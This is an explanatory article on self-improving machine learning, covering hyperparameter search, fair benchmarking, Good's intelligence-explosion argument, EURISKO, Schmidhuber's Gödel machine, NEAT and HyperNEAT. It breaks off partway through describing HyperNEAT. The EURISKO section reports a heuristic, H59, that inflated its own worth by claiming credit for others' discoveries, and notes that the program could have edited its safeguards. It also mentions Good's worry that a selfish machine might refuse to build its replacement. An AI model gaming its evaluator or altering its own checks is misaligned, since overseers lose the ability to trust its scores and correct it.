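# Self-Improving Machine Learning Systems to Date: HyperNEAT, Hypernetworks and AutoML

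## What a learning system consists of, and which parts can be improved

In machine learning, an algorithm fits a model to examples instead of a programmer writing out rules. People still choose the kind of model, fix its settings and write the procedure that fits it. HyperNEAT, hypernetworks and AutoML are families of methods that automate some of this work. HyperNEAT, which dates from the late 2000s, evolves a small neural network that specifies the connections of a large one. A hypernetwork is a network whose output serves as the weights of another network. AutoML (automated machine learning) covers programs that search over models, settings, network layouts and even learning rules. These systems are often called "self-improving", but whether the name is accurate depends on which part of the system changes and what changes it.

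### A network with two weights

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations with adjustable numbers in it. About the smallest recognisable one has a single input $x$, a single hidden neuron and a single output. The neuron multiplies $x$ by a number $a$, and puts zero in place of the result if it is negative. The output is the neuron's value times a second number $b$:

$$\hat{y} = b \cdot \max(0,\; a x)$$

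The numbers $a$ and $b$ are the network's weights. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, an input of 2 gives a neuron value of 1 and an output of 1. Large language models use the same kind of arithmetic, with billions of weights.

Suppose the right answer for an input of 2 is 3. A loss is a number that measures how wrong the output is. Here it can be the squared difference between the output and the right answer, $(1-3)^2 = 4$. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, usually by gradient descent. The gradient has one entry per weight, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. Here the entries are −8 for $a$ and −4 for $b$, so raising either weight lowers the loss, and raising $a$ lowers it faster. One step of gradient descent multiplies each entry by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.05, $a$ moves from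 0.5 to 0.9 and $b$ from 1 to 1.2. The output rises to 2.16 and the loss drops to 0.71.

That step did not change the architecture or the hyperparameters. The architecture is the network's layout, meaning how many neurons it has, how they are ordered and which operations join them. Hyperparameters are the settings that someone fixes before training starts, such as the learning rate and the number of steps. Feurer and Hutter (2019), in *Hyperparameter Optimization*, sort these settings into real numbers, whole numbers, yes-or-no switches and choices from a list. A few exist only if another setting has the right value, since the width of a fifth layer means nothing in a network with four. They also count the number of layers as a hyperparameter, so the border between architecture and settings is mostly a matter of convenience.

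The learner is the model being trained for a task. The learning procedure is everything that turns a starting learner into a trained one (the choice of data, the loss, the update rule and the settings).

### Search without a gradient

Evolutionary search can train the same network without calculus. The search again starts from $a = 0.5$, $b = 1$ and makes three copies with small random changes, called mutations: (0.7, 1.1), (0.4, 1.2) and (0.9, 0.9). The four pairs form a population. Each pair gets a fitness score, which here can be the loss with its sign reversed. The losses are 4 for the parent and 2.13, 4.16 and 1.90 for the copies. Selection keeps the best pair, (0.9, 0.9), as the parent of the next generation, and the cycle repeats until some pair is good enough. Many versions keep several parents and also use crossover, which combines parts of two parents into a child.

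Scoring three new candidates in this generation lowered the loss to 1.90, whereas one gradient step had lowered it to 0.71. The disadvantage of evolutionary search grows with millions of weights. In *The Basics*, a chapter of their textbook on neuroevolution, Risi, Tang and colleagues (2025) consider CMA-ES, one of the most popular evolutionary algorithms, a good choice below a thousand parameters and usable up to about ten thousand "if we're willing to be patient".

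Evolution has the advantage of needing only a score. For a robot, the score can be whether it fetched the ball, and nobody has to calculate how a slightly larger weight would have changed the outcome. Evolution can therefore also be used to choose an architecture. Adding a neuron is a discrete change, so there is no gradient to follow, but researchers can train the networks with and without it and see which does better.

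### One loop inside another

Somebody had to pick the learning rate of 0.05. Choosing it well is a search of its own, wrapped around training: an inner loop trains one learner, and an outer loop changes something about the set-up and runs the inner loop again. Franceschi, Frasconi and colleagues (2018), in *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning*, treat the two loops as one optimisation problem nested inside another. In its simplest form:

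$$\lambda^{*} = \arg\min_{\lambda \in \Lambda} L_{\text{val}}\big(w^{*}(\lambda)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad w^{*}(\lambda) = \arg\min_{w} L_{\text{train}}(w, \lambda)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a configuration, meaning everything the outer loop can set, and $\Lambda$ is the search space, the set of configurations it can propose. The letter $w$ is all the weights together, and "arg min" means "the value that makes the following smallest". The right side describes training, which finds the weights with the lowest loss on the training examples. The left side describes the outer loop, which compares the trained learners on validation examples that training never used.

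The outer loop needs to judge networks on examples separate from the training data, because networks can memorise that data. Engineers use techniques such as dropout and weight decay to limit this. *What Is Hyperparameter Optimization?*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, points out that setting these to zero gives a small training loss but may hurt performance on new data. An outer loop that judged networks by training loss would therefore switch these techniques off.

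One round of the outer loop is short enough to do by hand. The training example is the one above (input 2, answer 3), and the validation example is input 1 with answer 1.6. For each learning rate, we run two steps of gradient descent from $a = 0.5$, $b = 1$.

| | Learning rate 0.05 | Learning rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output on the training example, after one step | 2.16 | 3.64 |
| Output on the training example, after two steps | 2.98 | 2.01 |
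| Validation loss after one step | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Validation loss after two steps | 0.01 | 0.35 |

The outer loop keeps 0.05. If it had stopped each run after one step to save time, it would have kept 0.1, which is the wrong choice for any longer run. At 0.1 the steps overshoot, the next two outputs are 3.93 and 1.55, and training never converges.

The hand calculation also departs from the formula, which assumes that training reaches the minimum. In this network, every pair of positive weights with $a \times b = 1.5$ fits the training example perfectly and has the same validation loss, so all learning rates that reached such a pair would be equally good. The learning rate matters because real training stops early or fails to reach the minimum. Franceschi and colleagues therefore replace the exact minimum with the weights that a training algorithm reaches after a set number of steps, which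 lets $\lambda$ include the step size or even the update rule. They prove that the solutions of this approximate problem approach those of the exact one as the number of steps grows, but the proof requires a single best set of weights for each configuration, a condition that even this two-weight network doesn't meet. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes another weakness, which is that an outer loop can overfit to the validation examples if it uses the same ones repeatedly.

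*Dive into Deep Learning* also runs a small outer loop. It draws five learning rates at random between 0.0001 and 1, trains a simple classifier of clothing pictures with each, and records the validation error. The two smallest rates, both near 0.0004, give an error of about 35%. A rate of 0.90 gives 22.4%, 0.016 gives 19.9% and 0.025 gives 18.8%. The model and the data are the same each time, so changing the learning rate alone shifts the error by about sixteen percentage points.

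### What changes, what changes it, and who judges

The learning rate is only one of the things an outer loop can work on. The candidates are:

- the weights, by evolving them or by having another network output them;
- the architecture;
- the hyperparameters;
- the update rule, meaning the formula that turns gradients into new weights;
- the search method that the outer loop itself uses.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a review of robot learning, defines an improver as whatever proposes or selects revisions to the learning procedure. It can be a person, a fixed rule, a search process or a learned component. An evaluator is whatever scores the result. Almost any method can then be classified by what changes, what changes it, and who or what judges the result.

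| Method | What changes | What changes it | Who or what judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Weights | A fixed formula | Training loss |
| Evolving a network's weights | Weights | Mutation and selection | A fitness function that a person wrote |
| Tuning by hand | Hyperparameters | A person | The person, reading validation scores |
| Random search | Hyperparameters | Random draws | Validation loss |
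| Architecture search with a trained controller | Architecture | A second network, which trains on the scores of its earlier proposals | Validation accuracy |
| Learned optimiser | Update rule | An outer training run over many tasks | Loss on those tasks |

The answers suggest that these methods are less self-improving than their names imply. In the architecture-search row, the controller gets better at proposing networks, but, as Luo and colleagues observe, the rule that trains it stays as its designers wrote it. The same is true of the learned optimiser and its outer training run. A system would be improving recursively if its gains also made it better at finding further gains, and a claim that a system does this needs its own tests.

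The search space and the evaluator, both usually written by people, also limit what the system can improve. A search can only return configurations that are in its search space. An outer loop raises the evaluator's score, which improves the learner only as long as the score is a good measure of the learner's performance.

### Measuring a gain fairly

An outer loop keeps the best score so far, so that score can never fall. Some of its improvement is luck, because training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so the same configuration scores differently from run to run. If ten configurations all have a true accuracy of 90% and a run-to-run spread (standard deviation) of half a point, the best of the ten will score about 90.8% on average, even though nothing has improved. The remedy is to retrain the winner with new random starts and score it on a test set, a third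 group of examples that neither loop has used.

In a matched comparison, two systems differ only in the part under test and have the same data, compute, evaluation and tuning. Feurer and Hutter hold that a comparison of methods is fair only if all of them get the same level of tuning on the problem at hand. As an invented example, suppose fifty trials of tuning would add 1.1 points to the score of either a new architecture or an old one. If only the new one were tuned, the comparison would favor it by 1.1 points that came from the tuning.

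| | Default settings | Best of fifty trials |
|---|---|---|
| Old architecture | 90.0% | 91.1% |
| New architecture | 89.9% | 91.0% |

A researcher who has spent months on the new architecture will have tuned it, and may well take the old one's figure from an earlier paper. The published comparison is then 91.0% against 90.0%, a gain of one point. Within either column, however, the new architecture scores a tenth of a point lower than the old one.

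In language modelling, a design found by automated architecture search lost its published lead over an older design when both were tuned the same way. The usual measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, the published perplexities were 69.0 for an LSTM (a network design from 1997) with 28 million weights and 64.0 for the searched cell, with 25 million. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, gave both designs a budget of 24 million weights and the same automatic tuner. The LSTM then reached 58.3 and the searched cell 59.7.

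The LSTM's best result on this text came from a four-layer version, while the searched cell ran with only one layer. With one layer each, they scored 59.5 and 59.7, a difference well below the 1.0 that Melis and colleagues regard as statistically robust, so these results don't establish that the LSTM is better on this text. On Wikitext-2, another text collection, the one-layer LSTM led clearly, 65.9 to 69.8. Melis and colleagues suspect that the searched cell had overfitted to the Penn Treebank, where the search had chosen it, but they wanted results from deeper versions before drawing that conclusion.

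Update rules have the same problem. AdamW, an elaboration of gradient descent, is the standard rule for training language models, and many papers have claimed that their new rules are 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) retuned AdamW and ten other rules, one setting at a time, until no change helped. After retuning, none of the other rules was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the speedup was only about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion weights, the largest size they trained. Correcting only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast on a small model, as large a gain as most of the new rules had promised. They also found that the rules' rankings could change partway through training, as the ranking of the two learning rates did above.

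Giving two optimizers the same settings can make a comparison between them unfair. Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay is about 0.1 for AdamW and about 0.6 for Lion, so using the same value for both puts one at a disadvantage. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, lists nine groups of settings to tune for a strong AdamW baseline and recommends comparable tuning budgets for the optimizers being compared.

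Tuning, like any outer loop, takes computing time because each trial is a full training run. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes an image classifier that takes a little over two hours to train on one rented machine, so testing ten configurations takes about a day. Random search needs 59 trials, or about five days on that machine, for a 95% chance of testing at least one configuration in the best 5% of the search space. If the settings it finds make later training 10% faster, each run saves about twelve minutes, and the search recovers its computing time after roughly 590 runs. If they improve accuracy instead, the fair comparison is with a baseline that had the same five days of computing time.

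## Early ideas of a machine that improves itself, 1965 to 2003

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the British statistician I. J. Good wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He developed this remark into an argument during the 1960s. Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO, begun in 1976, was an early attempt to build something like this, and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed three further designs between 1987 and 2003.

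### Good's argument

The best-known version is in Good (1966), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, an article that most writers date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, treats the passage that follows from this definition as the basic argument for an "intelligence explosion". It has four steps:

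1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine is therefore a better designer than any person. Since people designed it, it should be able to design something better than itself.
4. The new machine is a better designer again, so the process repeats and machine intelligence leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good gave little argument that the process would repeat. He went straight from "even better machines" to an intelligence explosion, but a better machine need not be a better designer of machines. Even if it is, the gains may shrink. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points to a design ability of 100, the next adds 5, the next 2.5, and so on. Ability would keep rising but never pass 120.

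A later method is recursive only if it achieves the repetition in step 4. An architecture search that returns a better image classifier is not recursive, because the classifier cannot design architectures.

In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably match a human baby by spending many times as much, and a baby Newton by spending a small percentage more. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. This route assumes that intelligence keeps rising with spending on hardware. Good admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but he thought this unlikely.

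He also worried that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. He proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. He guessed that the date would be 1978. In the later article, he thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He added that it would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The essay *Technological Singularity* quotes this condition in full.

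Good said little about the mechanism. In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he predicted that the first such machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he declined to guess what principles its successors would use.

### EURISKO

EURISKO grew out of AM, a program that Lenat wrote in the 1970s to discover mathematical concepts. AM used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to decide what to try next, and it stored each concept as a short piece of code in the programming language Lisp. To generalise "a set of sets", for example, it could replace "set" with "list" in the code and get "a list of lists", which is also a meaningful concept. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) attributes much of AM's success to this close fit between Lisp and mathematics. As AM went on, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and random edits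 to them stopped producing anything useful. AM also had no way to discover heuristics for the new areas it opened up, which Lenat and Brown describe as its apparent limitation in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*.

EURISKO was supposed to fix this by storing heuristics in the same form as concepts, so that a heuristic that could edit concepts could also edit other heuristics. Each heuristic was a record with named slots for its conditions, its actions, its history and its "worth", a number from 0 to 1000. At first, each heuristic consisted of two large blocks of code, a condition and an action, and an edit to a large block nearly always broke it. Over six years, Lenat divided the blocks among dozens of specialised slots, reducing the average piece from 60 lines to 3. Edits then began to produce usable heuristics.

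In one run, a rule for generalising successful operations led EURISKO to work on a heuristic called H12. H12 checked whether several conditions all held, and EURISKO made a variant that required only one of them. The variant passed its preliminary test far more often but was relevant no more often than H12. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several candidate rules that would have prevented the mistake, such as never replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. It gave each rule only some chance of being followed and recorded how each performed. The rule about AND and OR became permanent, as did a variant of another candidate.

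### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's best-known success came in a tournament of the wargame Traveller, in which each player spends a budget of a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. The rules filled more than a hundred pages. Lenat typed in 146 new records to describe the game and supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated battles between the versions, and tried to turn the differences between winners and losers into design rules, which then guided the next alterations.

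EURISKO's final fleet had 96 ships, mostly slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile weapons. Most opponents brought about twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire destroyed about 15 of EURISKO's ships and 5 of the enemy's, and after five exchanges the enemy had none left. The fleet won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and a new EURISKO fleet won in 1982.

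Lenat did much of the work himself. He reviewed the runs about every twelve hours of machine time, removed heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the wins and EURISKO 40%, and said that neither could have won alone. He ran no comparison that could separate their contributions, such as the same number of simulated battles with a fixed set of heuristics.

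The winning designs also depended on quirks in the game's rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next power of ten below, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit did no harm. Lenat acknowledged that most of the discoveries were loopholes with little application to real naval design, but they served his aim of winning the tournament.

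EURISKO's second win offers some evidence of recursion. EURISKO had extracted a rule from the 1981 simulations that the right choice is usually nearly extreme. In 1982 this rule led it quickly to a ship with practically no defence, which filled a key role in the new fleet. An earlier gain had made a later search easier, as Good's argument requires. However, this happened once, within one game, and Lenat did not measure how much time the rule saved.

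### Why EURISKO stalled

EURISKO produced few good heuristics for the computing time it used. In about 500 hours on mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts. Lenat judged 200 of them interesting, and 11 of those were valuable new heuristics. None was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat tried EURISKO in eight fields and reported that it found both valuable concepts and useful new heuristics in two of them, Traveller and the design of three-dimensional computer chips.

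Part of the difficulty was the language EURISKO used to store its rules. Small edits worked only while each slot held a small, predictable piece of code, so the set of slots had to grow with the knowledge. Lenat reports one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics. EURISKO could propose some of these itself, but he had designed most of the vocabulary over years of trial and error. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, argue that current AI systems still have this weakness because they recombine the concepts they were given and rarely invent lasting new ones.

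EURISKO was also bad at changing its own code. Lenat had stored the control program as editable records so that EURISKO could improve it, but edits to those records always caused bugs. Elsewhere in the code, replacing a Lisp equality test with a faster, stricter one occasionally improved the program but caused many errors.

Letting the program edit its evaluator caused a different problem. A new heuristic called H59 quickly reached a worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat found that whenever another rule made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The program could also have edited any safeguard he wrote, so he finally made a small part of the code impossible for the program to change, and the system worked better.

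In 1984 Lenat turned to Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. EURISKO never produced heuristics that could sustain further progress without his selection.

### Evolving the method of search

Ordinary evolutionary search changes the candidate solutions but keeps the mutation and crossover rules a programmer wrote. In his 1987 diploma thesis, *Evolutionary Principles in Self-Referential Learning*, Schmidhuber proposed evolving those rules too.

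A second population holds small mutation programs that alter the candidates in the first. Each mutation program is scored by how well the candidates it produces perform. Suppose a parent network has a loss of 4, one mutation program produces children with losses of 3.8 and 4.1, and another produces children with losses of 2.1 and 1.9. Selection keeps the second program. Because mutation programs are themselves programs, a third population can alter them, a fourth can alter the third, and so on, with no limit in principle.

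In practice, computing time limits how many levels of such programs are feasible. If scoring one network takes a second, scoring a mutation program on a hundred networks takes a hundred seconds. Scoring a program that writes mutation programs, by testing a hundred of the programs it writes, takes nearly three hours. One level higher, a single score takes more than eleven days. A person must also write the rules for the top level, unless that level can modify itself.

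### A network that changes its own weights

Schmidhuber's 1993 paper *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* put all the levels into one network. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries information from one time step to the next. Besides the usual inputs and outputs for its task, it has others that deal with its own weights.

At each step, one group of outputs gives the address of a weight to read, and the network receives that weight's value as an input at the next step. Another group gives the address of a weight to change, and a further output gives the size of the change. Addresses are binary, so ten outputs can select any of 1,024 weights. If the outputs select a weight of 0.5 and a change of 0.1, the weight becomes 0.6 from then on. The network also receives its own errors as input, so it can in principle learn by adjusting its weights in response to mistakes. The weights that compute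 the changes are in the same matrix, so the network can change those too.

A network with random weights would make useless changes to itself, so it needs suitable weights to start from. Schmidhuber derived a form of gradient descent that finds them. It runs the network through a sequence, letting the network change its own weights along the way, and then adjusts the starting weights to lower the total error. A person still supplies this outer procedure, and the network cannot alter it.

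Schmidhuber presented the paper as proof that such a network was possible, and he acknowledged its drawbacks. Each time step needed a lot of computation, and the error had many local minima, where gradient descent gets stuck short of the best solution. In the related fast-weights method, which belongs with hypernetworks, one network changes the weights of another. Researchers returned to self-referential networks much later, in work on learned learning rules.

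### The Gödel machine

EURISKO and the two earlier Schmidhuber designs keep a change if it seems to have worked so far. A change can look good in a few trials and do harm later, especially if it damages the part of the system that finds improvements. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which he described in 2003, makes a change only after proving that it is worthwhile. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose 1931 work used mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

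The machine has a program that deals with its environment, a proof searcher, and a utility function, which gives the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. It works as follows:

1. The designer writes down axioms, the statements that the proofs may assume. They describe the hardware, the machine's complete initial program, the utility function, and whatever the designer knows about the environment.
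2. The machine runs its ordinary program and, alongside it, the proof searcher, which generates proofs from the axioms.
3. The searcher looks for a proof that running a particular rewrite now would give more utility than leaving the program alone and continuing the search.
4. If it finds one, the machine runs the rewrite. This can replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.
5. The new program carries on from there.

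In symbols, with $U$ for expected utility and $p'$ for the rewritten program, the searcher needs a proof that

$$U(\text{switch to } p' \text{ now}) > U(\text{keep the current program and go on searching})$$

The right-hand side includes everything that further searching might find. Suppose the machine has 100 hours left and completes 10 tasks an hour, and a rewrite would raise this to 11 but delete the proof searcher. Switching gives 1,100 tasks, against 1,000 with no change. If further searching would lead to an expected total of 1,200, the inequality is false, so sound axioms will not yield a proof of it. This prevents an early improvement from blocking better later ones. Schmidhuber proved that any rewrite the machine makes is optimal in this sense if the axioms are sound, but not that the machine will ever find one.

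A Gödel machine's utility function is part of its software, so a rewrite could change it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines open-ended self-improvement as a process that also changes the criteria of improvement, with no fixed external anchor. A Gödel machine could change its criteria, but only if the change scored higher under the existing ones, so the designer's choice of the first utility function has a lasting influence.

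### Why nobody has built a useful Gödel machine

The main obstacle is the proof. Comparing two learning rates on validation examples gives evidence of which will do better on future examples, but doesn't prove it. For a proof, the axioms would have to describe how the future data arises, and in most practical problems nobody knows this. Axioms can include probabilities, but then the proof is only as reliable as those probabilities.

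Even where a proof exists, finding it can take too long. A proof written in 100 bits, about the length of a dozen typed characters, is one of roughly $10^{30}$ possible strings. A blind search that checked a billion strings a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. A designer can give the machine better search methods at the start, but proofs about a whole program and its future would be far longer than 100 bits.

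Gödel's theorem sets a further limit. Any consistent set of axioms that covers ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine may never be able to prove that some useful rewrites are useful. Schmidhuber accepted this limit. It matters less in practice than the other two problems, which already rule out nearly every change an engineer would want to make to a learning system.

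Chen and colleagues describe both Good's argument and the Gödel machine as theoretical endpoints, proposed decades before any system could plausibly attempt them. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 program that uses a language model to rewrite its own code, tests its changes on programming tasks instead of proving that they are improvements.

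## HyperNEAT, 2002 to 2009: evolving a small network that specifies a large one

Evolutionary search is slow in networks with many weights. HyperNEAT addresses this problem by evolving a small network, often with a couple of dozen connections, that serves as a formula for the weights of a large one. It combines two methods that Kenneth Stanley had helped to develop: NEAT, a 2002 algorithm that evolves a network's layout and weights together, and compositional pattern-producing networks (CPPNs), small networks from 2006 that generate spatial patterns. HyperNEAT addresses a narrower problem than EURISKO or a Gödel machine and, unlike them, never changes its own search method.

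### Evolving layout and weights together

NEAT stands for NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies. Neuroevolution means evolving neural networks, and traditional methods evolved only the weights. Researchers chose the layout beforehand, usually with one layer of hidden neurons, and found a suitable number of neurons by trial and error. In *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*, Stanley and Miikkulainen argued that evolving the layout as well could make the search faster. But a method with a fixed layout had recently solved the hardest available test five times as fast as one that evolved layouts, by restarting with a random number of hidden neurons whenever it got stuck.

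NEAT uses a direct encoding, in which the genome lists every connection in the network. Each entry, or connection gene, gives the two neurons it joins, its weight, and whether it is on or off. Some mutations change weights. Others add a connection between two unconnected neurons or put a new neuron in the middle of an existing connection. To insert a neuron, NEAT turns the old connection off and adds two new ones, one into the new neuron with weight 1 and one out of it with the old weight, so the network's output changes only slightly.

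Crossover is harder because two parents can list the same hidden neurons in different orders. If one parent lists three neurons as A, B, C and the other lists them as C, B, A, a child that takes its first neuron from the second parent and the rest from the first gets C, B, C and loses A. Ten hidden neurons have more than 3.6 million possible orders. When the parents' layouts also differ, a position in one genome may have no counterpart in the other. Some researchers had given up on crossover for this reason.

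NEAT solves the problem with historical markings. It keeps one counter for the whole run. Whenever a mutation creates a new gene, that gene gets the next number and keeps it in all later generations. Two genes with the same number share an origin, so they describe the same connection even if their weights differ. If the same structural mutation happens twice in one generation, NEAT gives both copies the same number.

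In the invented example below, both parents have inputs X and Y, an output Z and a hidden neuron H inherited from a common ancestor. Parent 1 later gained a connection from Y to H, and parent 2 gained one from Z to itself. Parent 1 is fitter.

| Marking | Connection | Parent 1 | Parent 2 | Child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X to Z | 0.7 (off) | 0.7 (off) | 0.7 (off) |
| 2 | Y to Z | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
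| 3 | X to H | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 4 | H to Z | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | Y to H | 0.3 | none | 0.3 |
| 6 | Z to Z | none | 0.6 | none |

The child takes each shared gene from either parent at random and the unshared genes only from the fitter parent, so it has the fitter parent's layout with some of the other parent's weights. Crossover can combine new structure from both parents only when their fitness is equal, because NEAT then chooses the unshared genes at random too.

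### Protecting new structure

A new neuron or connection usually lowers fitness at first, because its weights have had no time to adjust. Ordinary selection would remove it within a generation or so. NEAT therefore divides the population into species of similar networks, which compete mainly among themselves. It measures the distance between two genomes with the markings:

$$\delta = \frac{c_1 E}{N} + \frac{c_2 D}{N} + c_3 \overline{W}$$

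$E$ counts the unshared genes whose numbers lie beyond the other genome's highest (gene 6 above), and $D$ counts the remaining unshared genes (gene 5). $\overline{W}$ is the average difference in weight across the shared genes, which is 0.3 here. $N$ is the number of genes in the larger genome, though it can be set to 1 when both have fewer than 20. Stanley and Miikkulainen used 1 for $c_1$ and $c_2$ and 0.4 for $c_3$ in most of their experiments, with a distance threshold of 3 for grouping genomes into a species. The two parents are 1 + 1 + 0.12 = 2.12 apart, so they belong to the same species.

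NEAT then divides each network's fitness by the size of its species and gives each species offspring in proportion to the sum of these divided fitnesses. Suppose one species has 50 networks with a fitness of 10 each, and a new one has 5 networks with a fitness of 8 each. The sums are 10 and 8, so the large species gets about 31 of the next 55 offspring and the new one gets about 24. A rule that kept only the fittest 50 networks would have eliminated the new species.

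Every run starts from networks with no hidden neurons. Other methods that evolved layouts usually started from a random mixture of them, and so had to search over many weights that had not been shown to be useful. Starting small keeps the number of weights low throughout the search. This is possible because the population is divided into species, without which the first additions to the networks would die out.

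### How well NEAT worked

The main test was pole balancing. A cart on a short track carries two hinged poles, one a metre long and the other ten centimetres, and the network has to push the cart left or right so that neither pole falls. A network succeeded if it kept both poles up for 100,000 time steps, or half an hour of simulated time. When the network received the speeds of the cart and poles as inputs, NEAT needed 3,600 evaluations on average. ESP, the fixed-layout method that had done well by restarting, needed 3,800, which is not a significant difference.

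When a network isn't given the speeds, it has to calculate them from successive positions. On this version of the task, NEAT needed 33,184 evaluations, ESP needed 169,466 and Cellular Encoding, an older method that evolves instructions for growing a network, needed 840,000. ESP restarted about four times per solution and NEAT never did. Stanley and Miikkulainen found that the two searched at similar rates if restarts were excluded, so NEAT's advantage came from getting stuck less often. One of NEAT's solutions had a single hidden neuron, which computed whether the poles were falling towards or away from each other.

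They also removed parts of NEAT one at a time and repeated the easier version of the task. The averages exclude failed runs.

| Version | Average evaluations | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Full NEAT | 3,600 | 0% |
| No crossover | 5,557 | 0% |
| Random starting layouts | 23,033 | 5% |
| Random starting layouts, no species | 25,600 | 25% |
| Ten hidden neurons from the start, no growth | 30,239 | 80% |

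Crossover was the hardest part to design, but removing it made the smallest difference. The version without species also had random starting layouts, so it should be compared with the row above it. In that comparison, removing species mainly led to more failures. The last row shows that the rest of NEAT works poorly without growth. It doesn't show that a fixed layout is a handicap in itself, because ESP had one and did almost as well as NEAT.

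### The cost of one gene per connection

These networks were tiny. On the easier task, NEAT's solutions had zero to four hidden neurons. Large networks cause trouble for a direct encoding. Gauci and Stanley (2010) explain why in *Autonomous Evolution of Topographic Regularities in Artificial Neural Networks*, using checkers as an example. A piece can threaten its neighbour in the same way almost anywhere on the board, but a directly encoded network has a separate weight for each connection, so it must learn the relationship again at each place.

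A researcher who knows about a regularity can build it into the network. Gauci and Stanley mention that Togelius and Lucas cut the number of evaluations by a factor of eight by designing a symmetric network for a symmetric robot. With an indirect encoding, evolution instead works on a short description from which a program computes the connections, so it can find regularities that the researcher hasn't built in. Stanley and Miikkulainen had considered an indirect encoding for NEAT but decided against it because it can bias the search in ways that are hard to predict. The bias in Stanley's next proposal, towards spatially regular patterns, was easier to understand.

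### Patterns from simple functions

In an animal embryo, chemical gradients mark out the main axes of the body, and later gradients build on these to place segments and limbs. Many researchers had tried to imitate this by simulating growth. In 2006, Stanley's *Exploiting Regularity Without Development* proposed skipping the growth and computing the finished pattern directly. A compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) does this by taking the coordinates of a point and returning a value for that point, such as a shade of grey. Drawing the value at every point gives a picture.

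Each node in a CPPN applies a simple function, and the choice of function determines the kind of pattern. A Gaussian, the bell curve, has the same value at equal distances to the left and right of its centre, so it gives symmetry. A sine wave repeats, so it gives segments or stripes. Adding the coordinate itself makes either pattern vary from one side to the other. Four points on a line are enough to show the effect:

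| Function | x = −0.75 | x = −0.25 | x = 0.25 | x = 0.75 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−x²) | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.57 | Symmetry |
| exp(−x²) + 0.2x | 0.42 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.72 | Imperfect symmetry |
| sin(2πx) | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | Repetition |
| sin(2πx) + x | 0.25 | −1.25 | 1.25 | −0.25 | Repetition with variation |

Functions can also feed into each other. If a Gaussian of x is the only input to a sine wave, the sine wave receives the same number at x and at −x, so its stripes are mirrored around x = 0. Any other function in place of the sine wave would also give a symmetric result. One Gaussian node early in a CPPN can therefore make a complicated pattern symmetric, and no later node has to represent the two halves separately.

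A CPPN has the same structure as a neural network, except that its nodes can have different functions. NEAT therefore needed only small changes to evolve CPPNs. Each new node gets a random function from a fixed list, and the distance between genomes also counts how many functions differ. In Stanley's experiments, a person steered the evolution by evaluating the pictures that the CPPNs produced. The pictures contained symmetry, repetition and repetition with variation. This showed that CPPNs can express such patterns, but not that an automatic search could find useful patterns.

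### The HyperNEAT algorithm

A picture needs one value per point, whereas a neural network needs one weight per connection, and a connection has two ends. Gauci and Stanley (2007), in *Generating Large-Scale Neural Networks Through Discovering Geometric Regularities*, therefore gave the CPPN two points at once. With neurons on a flat sheet, it has four inputs:

$$\text{CPPN}(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2) = w$$

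The neuron at $(x_1, y_1)$ sends the signal, the one at $(x_2, y_2)$ receives it, and $w$ determines the weight. Four coordinates that each run from −1 to 1 describe a four-dimensional cube, or hypercube, in which each point stands for one possible connection. This gave the method its name, Hypercube-based NEAT. It works as follows:

1. A researcher gives every neuron of the large network a position. The network of positioned neurons is the substrate.
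2. For each possible connection, the program feeds the coordinates of both neurons into the CPPN and reads off $w$. This is a query.
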